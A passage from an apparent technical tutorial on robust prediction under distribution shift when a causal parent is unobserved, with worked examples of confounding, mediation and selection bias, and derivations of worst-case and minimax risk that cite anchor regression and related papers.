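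Suppose $X$ is the thermostat setting and $Z$ the number of hours that people spend at home. People who are at home more turn the heating up, and they also use gas for cooking and hot water, so $Z$ affects $Y$ both through $X$ and directly. A variable that influences both a feature and the outcome is a confounder. Let

$$X = Z + \eta, \qquad Y = X + Z + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is everything else that affects the setting, such as a taste for warm rooms, and is independent of $Z$. Both coefficients in the outcome equation are one. The dependence slope is

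$$\delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

| Environment | $\delta$ | Slope of $Y$ on $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathrm{Var}(\eta) = 1$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $\mathrm{Var}(Z) = 4$, $\mathrm{Var}(\eta) = 1$ | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| $\mathrm{Var}(Z) = 1$, $\mathrm{Var}(\eta) = 4$ | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Landlords set $X$ from outside | 0 | 1 |

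One more degree on the thermostat causes the same extra gas use in all four rows, but the rows differ in how much the setting reveals about the hours at home. In a town where some people work from home and others are always out, a high setting is a strong sign that someone is in all day, so the coefficient on $X$ is larger. Where tastes vary a lot, a high setting mostly means that somebody likes it warm. If landlords set the thermostats without asking the tenants, the setting carries no information about the tenants, and the coefficient on $X$ equals the causal coefficient.

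If people in the target spend $m$ more hours at home on average, the slope stays at 1.5, but the intercept moves:

$$E[Z \mid X] = m + 0.5\,(X - m) = 0.5m + 0.5X$$

So $E[Y \mid X] = 0.5m + 1.5X$, and a predictor trained on the source is too low by $0.5m$ at every setting. If $Z$ were independent of $X$, with the same $\gamma$, the predictor would be too low by $m$. The error is smaller here because the thermostat settings also rise, and this rise accounts for half of the shift.

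This case is fragile because $P(Z \mid X)$ runs against the causal direction. By Bayes' theorem it is proportional to $P(X \mid Z)P(Z)$, so it generally changes when the distribution of $Z$ or the mechanism of $X$ changes. However, if the variances of $Z$ and $\eta$ both double, $\delta$ is still 0.5, although the spread of $Y$ around the line grows. If $\eta$ is always zero, $X$ determines $Z$ exactly and $P(Y \mid X)$ is invariant.

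A change in how $X$ is generated can matter even though $X$ is in the model. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives the example of a tool that predicts lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use, without data on smoking. Smoking causes lung cancer, and doctors also prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. Aspirin has no effect on cancer in this example, so it helps predict cancer only because it is correlated with smoking. If one hospital gives aspirin mainly to smokers and another gives it to nearly everyone, aspirin use is good evidence of smoking in the first hospital and almost none in the second.

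To find such problems, they add a marker to the causal diagram pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between hospitals. $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable if, given the features, $Y$ is independent of every marker. In the example, smoking and the prescribing policy both affect aspirin use, so they become dependent when aspirin use is held fixed. The policy then gives information about smoking, and therefore about cancer. Using chest pain doesn't help, because aspirin relieves it. The only stable choice is to use none of the recorded features.

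### Confounder drift in general

The rows of the table rely on linear equations, but the main point does not. Barboza and colleagues prove a version for arbitrary mechanisms, in which only the distribution of the confounder changes. In the notation used here, $Z$ is a parent of both $X$ and $Y$ and has no parents of its own, and $W$ stands for any other parents of $Y$. The distribution of $Z$ changes and every other mechanism stays the same. Then:

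- $P(Y \mid X)$ may change.
- $P(Y \mid do(X), Z)$ does not change.

The expression $do(X = x)$ stands for an intervention that sets $X$ to $x$, as the landlords did.

For the claim about $P(Y \mid X)$, they apply the averaging formula to all the other parents of $Y$, with weights $P(z, w \mid X)$. By Bayes' theorem these weights equal $P(X \mid z,w)P(z,w)/P(X)$. The weights depend on the distribution of $Z$, so if that distribution changes, they may change, and so may the average. The average could stay the same by coincidence, but in the linear model above with normal variables, any change in the mean or variance of $Z$ alters $P(Y \mid X)$ as long as $\gamma$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$ are not zero.

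For the other claim, intervening on $X$ does not change the equation for $Y$, so $P(Y \mid do(X), z, w)$ equals the invariant $P(Y \mid X, z, w)$. Averaging this over $W$ with weights $P(w \mid do(X), z)$ gives $P(Y \mid do(X), z)$. The weights depend only on mechanisms that have not changed, because once $Z$ is held at $z$, they do not depend on how common that value is. This step requires that none of the other parents of $Y$ cause $Z$. If $W$ influenced $Z$ and that link changed, the share of each $w$ among cases with $Z = z$ would change too.

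Barboza and colleagues illustrate the proposition with disease severity, which makes patients both more likely to be treated and less likely to recover. To see how far this can move the association between treatment and recovery, suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones get the treatment. Without treatment, 80% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases recover, and the treatment raises both rates by 10 percentage points.

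If half of the patients are severe cases, 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated are severe, so $\delta = 0.6$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, the slope is $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$. Recovery is 50% among the treated and 70% among the untreated. In a milder season with 2% severe cases, $\delta$ is only about 0.07, the slope is about $+0.06$, and recovery is 86% among the treated and 80% among the untreated. Treatment now predicts higher recovery instead of lower, even though the drug's effect and the way doctors choose whom to treat are unchanged.

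A forecaster who lacks $Z$ can make little use of the invariant quantity in the proposition, because it requires knowing each patient's severity. Barboza and colleagues acknowledge that observational data alone cannot identify this invariance when the confounder is unobserved.

They also simulated the effect with streams of 20,000 cases from three causal graphs, changing a confounder every 2,000 cases and tracking a decision tree that kept learning as the data came in. Its accuracy dropped after the changes, although the mechanism of the outcome stayed constant, and it dropped more when the equations were nonlinear. This agrees with the proposition, but the simulations don't isolate the effect of a hidden parent, because one of the three graphs has only observed confounders and the other two mix changes to hidden and observed ones. Their measure of change in $P(Y \mid X)$, which compares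 logistic regressions fitted to different windows of data, also rose when they shifted an ordinary feature, although that shift shouldn't change $P(Y \mid X)$. Part of the measured change is probably due to logistic regression fitting curved class boundaries badly.

### An included feature causes the missing parent

Now turn the arrow around. If $X$ causes $Z$ and $Z$ causes $Y$, then $Z$ is a mediator. The running gas example is of this type, since the climate influences how builders seal houses. Let

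$$Z = bX + \eta, \qquad Y = \beta X + \gamma Z + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is now the noise in $Z$, independent of $X$. The dependence slope is $b$, and the slope of $Y$ on $X$ is $\beta + \gamma b$. Neither the variance of $X$ nor its mean appears in it. The climate can become colder or more variable, or somebody can choose $X$ by lottery, and the slope is the same. The formula has not failed here. $P(Z \mid X)$ is simply the mechanism of $Z$, so it is as stable as that mechanism is.

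With $\beta = \gamma = 1$, $b = 0.5$, $\mathrm{Var}(X) = 2$, $\mathrm{Var}(\eta) = 0.5$ and all variables normal, $Z$ in the mediator model has variance 1 and covariance 1 with $X$, as in the first row of the table, and the slope of $Y$ on $X$ is 1.5. The joint distribution of $X$, $Z$ and $Y$ is the same as in the confounder model, so even an analyst who had measured $Z$ could not tell the two models apart from this environment alone. If someone then sets $X$ from outside, the slope falls to 1 in the confounder model and stays at 1.5 in the mediator model.

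The 1.5 is also a causal quantity in the mediator model. It is the total effect of $X$, the sum of the direct effect $\beta$ and the effect through $Z$, and a randomised trial of $X$ would estimate it. For someone who only wants to predict $Y$ from $X$, leaving out such a $Z$ reduces only precision, provided that the mechanism of $Z$ does not change.

If that mechanism changes, the relation changes too. When a city pays to seal every window, $b$ becomes zero and the slope falls from $\beta + \gamma b$ to $\beta$. If only the average of $\eta$ moves, by $m$, the slope stays the same and the intercept moves by $\gamma m$. If only its variance changes, the line stays the same but the spread of the errors around it changes. Barboza and colleagues cover the general case in a companion proposition. A change in one variable's mechanism may change the distribution of $Y$ given a cause of that variable,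 but it does not change the distribution of $Y$ given a feature further down the chain that blocks every path between the changed variable and $Y$.

In a well-known medical failure of this kind, a model trained on hospitalised pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital tended to send asthma patients straight to intensive care, which was not among the features. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, so it would be used on patients before any admission policy had affected their care. Caruana and colleagues described the case in 2015, and Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) retell it in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*.

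Suppose, with made-up numbers, that asthma adds 5 percentage points to a 10% risk of death, that intensive care subtracts 9 points, and that 90% of asthma patients and 20% of other patients receive it. Then $\delta = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, and the apparent effect of asthma is $5 - 9 \times 0.7 = -1.3$ points. The death rate is 6.9% for asthma patients and 8.2% for the others. Among patients who don't receive intensive care, the rates are 15% and 10%. The relation between asthma and death would be the same in a hospital with more asthma patients but the same admission policy. The model fails because its intended use changes that policy, which is the mechanism that determines the missing parent.

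### Common causes

$X$ and $Z$ can also be correlated without either causing the other. Income might raise the thermostat setting and also buy a larger house, with house size as the missing parent. Let $C$ be income and

$$X = C + \eta_X, \qquad Z = C + \eta_Z$$

with independent noise terms. Then $\delta = \mathrm{Var}(C)/(\mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta_X))$, which has the same form as in the confounder case, with $C$ in place of $Z$. If all variances are one and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the slope is again 1.5. It rises to 1.8 if incomes vary more ($\mathrm{Var}(C) = 4$), falls to 1.2 if tastes in heating vary more ($\mathrm{Var}(\eta_X) = 4$), and drops to 1 if landlords set the thermostats. A change in how income translates into house size also alters it.

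If house sizes vary more for reasons unrelated to income, the noise variance $\mathrm{Var}(\eta_Z)$ grows but the slope stays at 1.5. In the confounder case, by contrast, every change in the variance of $Z$ changed the slope. If all houses in the target are larger by $m$ for reasons unrelated to income, the intercept moves by the full $m$, because the thermostat readings do not reflect the change.

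### Selected samples

Finally, $X$ and $Z$ may be independent in the population and correlated only in the data. This happens when both influence who gets into the sample. Being in the sample is then an effect of both that the analyst holds fixed, like aspirin use in the cancer example.

Suppose a home's coldness $X$ and draughtiness $Z$ are independent and standard normal, and a subsidy office records only hard-to-heat homes, those with $X + Z > 0$. A home in a mild place has to be draughty to be included, so $X$ and $Z$ are negatively correlated in the records. The dependence slope is about $-0.47$, and with $\beta = \gamma = 1$ a straight-line fit on $X$ has slope 0.53, compared with 1 among all homes. If the office tightens the rule to $X + Z > 2$, the fitted slope falls to 0.27. A model trained on these records would therefore underestimate the effect of cold by about half under the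 first rule and three quarters under the second, even though cold and draughts are unrelated in the population the model targets.

A new selection rule or a new distribution of $X$ or $Z$ under the old rule changes $\delta$. For example, a colder region has more homes that qualify on cold alone. Selection on $X$ only is harmless, as with the kidney models. Selection on $Y$, such as keeping only homes with high gas use, is worse than any case above because it also changes the distribution of $Y$ given both parents, so even the complete parent set is no longer invariant. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) treats selection bias and confounding that varies between environments as sources of the same problem, an association between feature and outcome that may not hold elsewhere.

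### Pooling several environments

With several source environments, the usual approach is to pool the data and fit one slope, which may not match the slope in any of the environments. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated a hidden confounder whose mean differed between environments. $Y$ increased with $X$ inside every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data had a negative slope, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed to generalise to new environments behaved similarly.

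The thermostat equations reproduce this if the missing parent lowers the outcome. Take $X = Z + \eta$ with unit variances, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = -1.5$. Within an environment, $\delta = 0.5$ and the slope is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. If the mean of $Z$ varies between environments with variance 4, the variance of $Z$ in the pooled data is 5, so $\delta = 5/6$ and the slope is $1 - 1.25 = -0.25$. This predictor has the lowest average error on the pooled data of any straight line in $X$, but it ranks the cases within each environment in the wrong order.

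Pooling is also a reason not to always keep the known causes. Zuo and Wang let users of their covariate selection method force known parents into the model, but warn that a forced parent can hurt prediction if it is correlated with an unobserved one, because its pooled coefficient partly reflects the missing parent. For example, suppose the thermostat setting has a small effect of its own, $\beta = 0.2$, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$ in every source. The fitted slope is then 0.7. In a target where landlords set the thermostats, the correct slope is 0.2, so the forecast is off by 0.5 for each unit of $X$. A forecast that ignored the thermostat would be off by only 0.2 per unit, although the setting is a true cause of gas use in both the sources and the target.

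## How the worst-case error grows with the correlation

A predictor that lacks $Z$ learns the slope $\beta + \gamma\delta_s$ in the source $s$, while the best slope in the target $t$ is $\beta + \gamma\delta_t$. How much this mismatch increases the prediction error depends on how widely $X$ varies in the target, so a slope error that is harmless in one target can cause large prediction errors in another.

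### The risk in a new environment

Suppose the source has enough data to pin down the best straight line in $X$ exactly, and call this line the source fit. With several features, $\beta$, $\delta$ and $X$ are vectors, and

$$f_s(X) = \gamma a_s + (\beta + \gamma\delta_s)^\top X$$

In the target, $Z = a_t + \delta_t^\top X + R$, so the error is

$$Y - f_s(X) = \gamma(a_t - a_s) + \gamma(\delta_t - \delta_s)^\top X + \gamma R + \varepsilon$$

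The remainder $R$ has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $X$ in the target, and $\varepsilon$ is independent of both, so the cross terms vanish when we square and average. Let $\Sigma_t$ be the covariance matrix of $X$ in the target and $\mathrm{Var}_t(Z \mid X)$ the variance of $R$, which is the conditional variance if the variables are normal. Then

$$\mathrm{Risk}_t(f_s) = \sigma^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t(Z \mid X) + \gamma^2 (\delta_t - \delta_s)^\top \Sigma_t\, (\delta_t - \delta_s) + \gamma^2 m^2$$

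$$m = E_t[Z] - E_s[Z] - \delta_s^\top\big(E_t[X] - E_s[X]\big)$$

The number $m$ is how far the mean of the missing parent has shifted beyond what the source line predicts from the shift in the mean of $X$. It is zero if none of the means shift.

The target error of every linear predictor in $X$ includes the terms $\sigma^2$ and $\gamma^2\mathrm{Var}_t(Z \mid X)$. The rest of the error comes from training on a different distribution, and refitting on labelled target data would remove it.

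We apply the formula to the four thermostat environments of the previous section, where $X = Z + \eta$ and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, with $\sigma^2 = 1$. The first environment is the source, so the source fit is $1.5X$. We assume that the landlords' settings have variance 2, as in the source. The last column gives the risk of the predictor $\beta X$, which someone might use after estimating $\beta$ in a randomised experiment on $X$.

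| Target | Unavoidable risk | Cost of the wrong slope | Risk of the source fit | Risk of $\beta X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| $\mathrm{Var}(Z) = 4$ | 1.8 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 5 |
| $\mathrm{Var}(\eta) = 4$ | 1.8 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Landlords set $X$ from outside | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The causal coefficient does better in the last two rows, where only the way $X$ arises has changed. In the second row the hours at home vary more, and $\beta X$ does much worse than the source fit because it ignores what can be inferred about those hours from the setting.

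With several features, a large change in $\delta$ can add very little error. Suppose the features are temperatures from two neighbouring weather stations, each with variance one, their correlation is 0.99, and $\delta_t - \delta_s = (1, -1)$. The quadratic form is then $2(1 - 0.99) = 0.02$, because the two errors almost cancel. If somebody moves one station to a hilltop and the correlation drops to zero, the same change in $\delta$ gives 2, a hundred times as much.

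### One feature with unit variances

To see the effect of the correlation alone, let there be one feature, let $X$ and $Z$ have mean zero and variance one in every environment, and let only their correlation $\rho$ change. Consider any predictor of the form $(\beta + \gamma c)X$. The source fit has $c = \rho_s$, and the causal coefficient alone has $c = 0$. The error is $\gamma(Z - cX) + \varepsilon$, so

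$$\mathrm{Risk}_t = \sigma^2 + \gamma^2(1 - 2c\rho_t + c^2)$$

For the source fit this is $\sigma^2 + \gamma^2(1 - 2\rho_s\rho_t + \rho_s^2)$, a straight line in $\rho_t$. If $\rho_t$ can be anything between $-r$ and $r$, the worst case is at the end where the sign of the correlation has flipped:

$$\max_{|\rho_t| \le r} \mathrm{Risk}_t(f_s) = \sigma^2 + \gamma^2\,(1 + 2r|\rho_s| + \rho_s^2)$$

With $\sigma^2 = \gamma^2 = r = 1$, this gives the following.

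| $\rho_s$ | Risk in the source | Risk if the correlation vanishes | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.36 | 2.64 | 4.24 |

The source risk falls as the worst-case risk rises. Holding out part of the source data for validation does not reveal this rise, since the held-out cases have the same $\rho_s$. An analyst who compares candidate predictors this way will favour the one that relies most on the correlation between $X$ and $Z$, which also has the highest worst-case risk.

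The worst-case loss is larger relative to the gain in the source when the correlation is weak. The gain is $\gamma^2\rho_s^2$, which shrinks with the square of $\rho_s$, but the loss also contains the term $2\gamma^2 r|\rho_s|$, which shrinks only in proportion to $|\rho_s|$. At $\rho_s = 0.2$, the source fit gains 0.04 in the source over a predictor with $c = 0$ and loses 0.44 in the worst case, 11 times as much. At $\rho_s = 0.8$, it gains 0.64 and loses 2.24, 3.5 times as much.

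The worst case with $r = 1$ is extreme, because it has $Z = -X$ exactly, but it gives a useful upper bound. While the variances and means stay fixed, the missing parent adds at most $4\gamma^2$ to the risk, so a parent with $\gamma = 0.1$ adds at most 0.04 however it is correlated with $X$. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) similarly uses a bound on the influence of an unmeasured confounder, for more general models. It represents the confounder's effect as a residual of limited size and takes the worst such residual to get a conservative upper bound on the worst-case loss.

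### A constant error can hide a Y|X shift

In the first row of the table, where $X$ and $Z$ are uncorrelated in the source, the risk is 2 for every $\rho_t$, even though $P(Y \mid X)$ can shift a lot. With $\beta = 1$ and $\rho_t = 0.8$, for example, the best slope rises from 1 in the source to 1.8 in the target, where a refitted predictor would have risk 1.36. The old predictor's errors are as large on average as before, but they now depend on $X$. Its forecasts are too low by 1.6 on average at $X = 2$ and too high by the same amount at $X = -2$. An analyst who monitors only the overall error would miss this shift.

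The identity $1 - 2c\rho_t + c^2 = (1 - \rho_t^2) + (c - \rho_t)^2$ explains why. The risk depends on the distance between the predictor's $c$ and the target correlation $\rho_t$. As the correlation strengthens, $X$ carries more information about $Z$ and the first term shrinks, but when $c = 0$ the second term grows by exactly the same amount. No single $c$ is best in two environments with different correlations. Reddy and colleagues, who measure the information that predictions carry about the outcome, similarly prove that generalising well when hidden confounders shift requires learning relations specific to each environment.

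### When the causal coefficient alone does better

The predictor $\beta X$ has risk $\sigma^2 + \gamma^2$ whatever $\rho_t$ is, so 2 in the example. For a positive $\rho_s$, the source fit has lower risk exactly when

$$\rho_s^2 < 2\rho_s\rho_t, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \rho_t > \rho_s/2$$

The source fit is the better choice when $\rho_t$ is closer to $\rho_s$ than to zero, so the threshold is $\rho_s/2$. A correlation of 0.8 in the source can therefore fall to 0.4 before the source fit becomes the worse choice.

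Because the risk is linear in $\rho_t$, its average over many targets depends only on the average correlation $\bar\rho$, and the best choice is $c = \bar\rho$. If correlations are expected to scatter around 0.5, $\beta + 0.5\gamma$ is the best choice on average, even if a few targets have negative correlations. The scatter matters only for the worst-case risk.

### The minimax slope when the correlation has a known range

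Suppose an analyst knows that $\rho_t$ lies between $a$ and $b$, with $a > 0$. The slope with the lowest worst-case risk is then

$$\beta + \gamma a$$

The proof starts with the environment where $\rho_t = a$. The best slope there is $\beta + \gamma a$, with risk $\sigma^2 + \gamma^2(1 - a^2)$. At any $\rho_t$ in the range, the risk of this slope is $\sigma^2 + \gamma^2(1 - 2a\rho_t + a^2)$, which falls as $\rho_t$ rises, so it is highest at $\rho_t = a$. Any other slope has a higher risk at $\rho_t = a$ and therefore a higher worst-case risk. If the variables are normal, the result extends to nonlinear functions of $X$, because the best predictor at $\rho_t = a$ is then a straight line.

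When $\rho_s = 0.8$ and the range is 0.3 to 0.9, still with $\sigma^2 = \gamma^2 = 1$, the worst-case risk is 2.16 for the source fit, 2.00 for the causal coefficient and 1.91 for the minimax slope. These differences are small, and if the target is just like the source, the minimax slope has a higher risk than the source fit, 1.61 compared with 1.36.

By the same argument, the minimax slope is $\beta$ if the range includes zero and $\beta + \gamma b$ if the whole range is negative. In each case it is the slope closest to $\beta$ among those that are best in some environment. This parallels a theorem in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (2014) about regression coefficients that vary within the data. The coefficient vector that explains the most variance in the least favourable case is the point closest to zero in the convex hull of the possible coefficients, and it is zero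 if the hull contains zero. Here, subtracting $\beta X$ from the outcome leaves a slope of $\gamma\rho_t$, and the admissible value closest to zero is $\gamma a$ when the whole range is positive.

*Magging* (2014) points out that minimising the worst-case prediction error generally gives a different answer from maximising the worst-case explained variance, and that zero is special only for the latter. The two criteria agree here because $\gamma Z + \varepsilon$ has the same variance in every environment, so the error is that fixed variance minus whatever $X$ explains.

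The minimax slope is different if the shift is of another kind. Let $X$ cause $Z$ with a slope that varies from 0.3 to 0.9, while the noise in $Z$ keeps the same variance. Then $\mathrm{Var}_t(Z \mid X)$ is constant, the part of the risk that depends on the predictor is $(c - \delta_t)^2$, and the minimax choice is the midpoint, $c = 0.6$. Its worst-case excess is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the source fit at 0.8, 0.36 for $c = 0.3$ and 0.81 for the causal coefficient. In the earlier example, the environments with a weak correlation were also the noisiest, so they determined the worst case. Here all environments are equally noisy, so the midpoint is best. An analyst who has the range of $\delta$ right but the type of shift wrong would pick a slope that does worse than the source fit.

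### Shifts without a bound

So far $X$ has kept its variance. Now suppose that somebody can set $X$ from outside, independently of $Z$ and on any scale. With $X$ centred at zero and standard deviation $s$, the source fit has risk

$$\sigma^2 + \gamma^2\mathrm{Var}(Z) + \gamma^2\delta_s^2 s^2$$

This grows without limit as $s$ grows, so the worst-case risk is infinite for any non-zero $\delta_s$. A smaller $\delta_s$ only means that $s$ must be larger before the risk reaches a given level. With all variances and $\gamma$ equal to one, the risk reaches 4 at $s \approx 1.8$ if $\delta_s = 0.8$ and at $s \approx 7$ if $\delta_s = 0.2$, while the risk of $\beta X$ stays at 2.

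Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove more general versions of this, for interventions on $X$ that leave the hidden variables alone. Let $f(X)$ be the causal function, $g(X)$ a rival, and $\xi$ the rest of the outcome, here $\gamma Z + \varepsilon$. In environment $i$,

$$E_i[(Y - g)^2] = E_i[(f - g)^2] + E[\xi^2] + 2E_i[\xi(f - g)]$$

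If an intervention makes $X$ independent of the hidden variables, the last term vanishes and no other predictor has lower risk than $f$ under that intervention. Since $f$ has the same risk $E[\xi^2]$ in every environment, it is minimax optimal whenever the class contains at least one such intervention. For linear predictors, $\beta$ is also the only minimax solution when the variation of $X$ is unbounded in all directions, even if no intervention removes the confounding.

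The same equation limits how far a better predictor can be from the causal one. If $g$ has a worst-case risk no higher than that of $f$, then $E_i[(f-g)^2] \le -2E_i[\xi(f-g)]$ in every environment, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$E_i[(f - g)^2] \le 4\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$$

In the unit-variance example the right-hand side is 8, which allows any slope within about 2.8 of $\beta$. This is hardly a restriction. But if the class includes environments where $X$ has a standard deviation of 10, the slope has to be within about 0.28. The larger the shifts in $X$, the closer every competitive predictor's slope must be to the causal coefficient.

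All of this assumes that the shifts act on $X$ but not on $Z$. Suppose instead that, in the thermostat model, the spread of hours at home, $Z$, grows without bound. The error of a slope $b$ is $(2 - b)Z + (1 - b)\eta + \varepsilon$, so the worst-case risk is finite only at $b = 2$ and is infinite at the causal coefficient $b = 1$. When nearly all the differences in thermostat settings, $X$, come from differences in hours at home, a forecaster should use a slope on $X$ that includes the effects of both variables.

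### Shifts of limited size

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) argue in *Anchor regression* that real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large, so guarantees against perturbations of any size are too conservative. In a milder intervention on the thermostats, households keep their habits, but a campaign nudges each setting up or down by an amount $A$ unrelated to the occupants, with $E[A^2] \le M$. This weakens the link between $X$ and $Z$ but does not remove it.

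Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, give the worst-case risk in closed form for linear models with such shifts. For one feature with unit variance in the source, a slope $\beta + \gamma c$ has a worst-case risk equal to its source risk plus $M\gamma^2c^2$, and the best slope is

$$\beta + \frac{\gamma\rho_s}{1 + M}$$

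The table gives worst-case risks for $\rho_s = 0.8$ and $\sigma^2 = \gamma^2 = 1$.

| Bound $M$ on the shift | Source fit | $\beta X$ | Best slope for this $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 2 | 1.36 (at $\beta + 0.8$) |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.68 (at $\beta + 0.4$) |
| 3 | 3.28 | 2 | 1.84 (at $\beta + 0.2$) |
| 10 | 7.76 | 2 | 1.94 (at $\beta + 0.07$) |

The source fit and the causal coefficient have the same worst-case error at $M = 1$, where the nudges vary as much as the thermostat settings did in the source. This holds for any value of $\rho_s$. A stronger correlation increases the source fit's advantage when $M < 1$ and its disadvantage when $M > 1$.

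*Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) treats the least-squares fit and the causal coefficient as the two ends of a spectrum of predictors, each optimal for some class of shifts. Anchor regression is a way to move along this spectrum. An anchor is a variable, such as region or year, that influences the system but is not influenced by it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider linear models in which shifts can be up to $\lambda$ times as large, in mean square, as those the anchors produced in the training data. They prove that a predictor's worst-case error over these shifts exactly equals its training error, with weight $\lambda$ on the part of the squared error that the anchors explain and weight one on the rest.

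Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives least squares. As $\lambda$ grows, the estimate approaches the instrumental-variables estimate, which equals $\beta$ if the anchors vary enough and affect $Y$ only through $X$. To help in choosing $\lambda$, Bühlmann relates it to a percentile of the error when all variables are normal. For example, a predictor that minimises the criterion with $\lambda \approx 3.84$ also minimises the 95th percentile, over values of the anchor, of the expected squared error.

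Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor that is minimax optimal for one class of shifts can do worse than the causal function if the actual shifts fall outside that class, so the choice of bound matters. In the table's example, an analyst who plans for $M = 1$ but faces $M = 10$ gets a risk of 3.12, while $\beta X$ would have given 2.

### Why the source data do not reveal $\beta$

Most of these remedies require $\beta$, and the minimax slope also requires $\gamma$. The source fit gives only the sum $\beta + \gamma\delta_s$, and we can't separate its two terms when $Z$ is missing. Suppose the source data are normal, $X$ has variance one, the fitted slope is 1.8 and the residual variance is 1.36. Each of the following models, with $\mathrm{Var}(Z) = 1$, produces exactly these data.

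| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\rho_s$ | $\sigma^2$ | Risk of the source fit if somebody sets $X$ with variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 4.56 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 17.56 |

In the last model, $X$ has no effect on $Y$. A larger sample would not help distinguish the three models, because they imply the same joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$. The last column shows that the source fit might be perfectly safe or off by an order of magnitude, and we can't tell which from the data.

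This depends partly on normality. Christiansen and colleagues note that the causal function is not identifiable in a linear normal model with a single feature and no anchors, but can be identifiable in linear models with non-normal variables, because the shape of the distribution then provides extra information.

Data from more than one source can also help, depending on what differs between the sources. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) use two sources and assume only finite second moments. They derive the exact worst-case risk over distributions whose second moments exceed the average of the two sources' by at most a chosen multiple of a matrix built from the differences between the sources. As the multiple grows, their estimator moves from pooled least squares to a limit. For one feature with mean zero, that limit is the difference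 between the sources in the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, divided by their difference in the variance of $X$.

In the thermostat model, the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 3 in the source and the variance of $X$ is 2. In the environment where tastes vary more, they are 6 and 5, so the limit is $(6-3)/(5-2) = 1$, the causal coefficient $\beta$. In the environment where hours at home vary more, they are 9 and 5, so the limit is $(9-3)/(5-2) = 2$. That is the right slope for ever larger shifts in hours at home, but it is not $\beta$. The calculation recovers $\beta$ only when the covariance between $X$ and the missing parent is the same in both environments, which the analyst has to assume.

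Kostin and colleagues show that, with several features, data from shifted environments determine $\beta$ only along the directions in which $X$ shifted during training. If a target can shift $X$ in a new direction, the worst-case risk over all models that fit the data is infinite unless the analyst assumes a bound on $\beta$.

Return to the example with the fitted slope of 1.8, and suppose outside knowledge limits $\beta$ to between $-2$ and $2$. A predictor with slope $b$ then has a worst-case risk of

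$$1.36 + (1.8 - b)^2 + M(2 + |b|)^2$$

over shifts of size up to $M$ and over every model compatible with the data. For $M = 0.25$ the best slope is 1.04, well below the fitted one. For $M$ of 0.9 or more it is zero, so the safest forecast ignores $X$, although $X$ has a correlation of 0.84 with the outcome in the source. Kostin and colleagues find the same behaviour in general: under large shifts in new directions, the best predictor abstains from using those directions.

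## When other features stand in for the missing parent

A forecaster who lacks $Z$ often has proxies for it, which are observed features that are not parents of $Y$ but carry information about the omitted parent. Suppose nobody measured how draughty the houses are, but a sensor in each house recorded how much pollen got in over the winter. Draughty houses let in more pollen, and cold winters have less of it because fewer plants flower. Pollen has no effect on gas use, so a strictly causal predictor ignores it. Without data on draughtiness, ignoring pollen can make predictions much less accurate, but whether pollen is safe to use depends on what changes in the target.

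### Why a non-causal feature becomes useful

Zuo and Wang study this with a small linear model. Let $X$ be the included parent, $Z$ the omitted one and $W$ the proxy:

$$Y = X + Z + \varepsilon, \qquad W = Z - X + \eta$$

All four of $X$, $Z$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance one. (Zuo and Wang write $C_1$ for $Z$, $C_2$ for $X$, and $X$ for the proxy, so their equations are $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon$ and $X = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise}$.)

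With both parents in the model, $W$ is useless. Once we know $X$ and $Z$, only $\varepsilon$ is left to predict, and $W$ carries no information about it. Without $Z$, we can add the cold back to the pollen count and get $W + X = Z + \eta$, a noisy reading of how draughty the house is. Half of the variance of this reading comes from $Z$ and half from noise, so the best guess of $Z$ is half the reading. The best predictor is therefore

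$$f(X, W) = X + \tfrac{1}{2}(W + X) = 1.5X + 0.5W$$

The predictor that uses $X$ and the proxy has error $\tfrac12 Z - \tfrac12\eta + \varepsilon$, so its risk is $0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5$. The predictor with $X$ alone has risk 2 and a predictor with both parents has risk 1, so the proxy removes half of the extra risk from leaving out the second parent.

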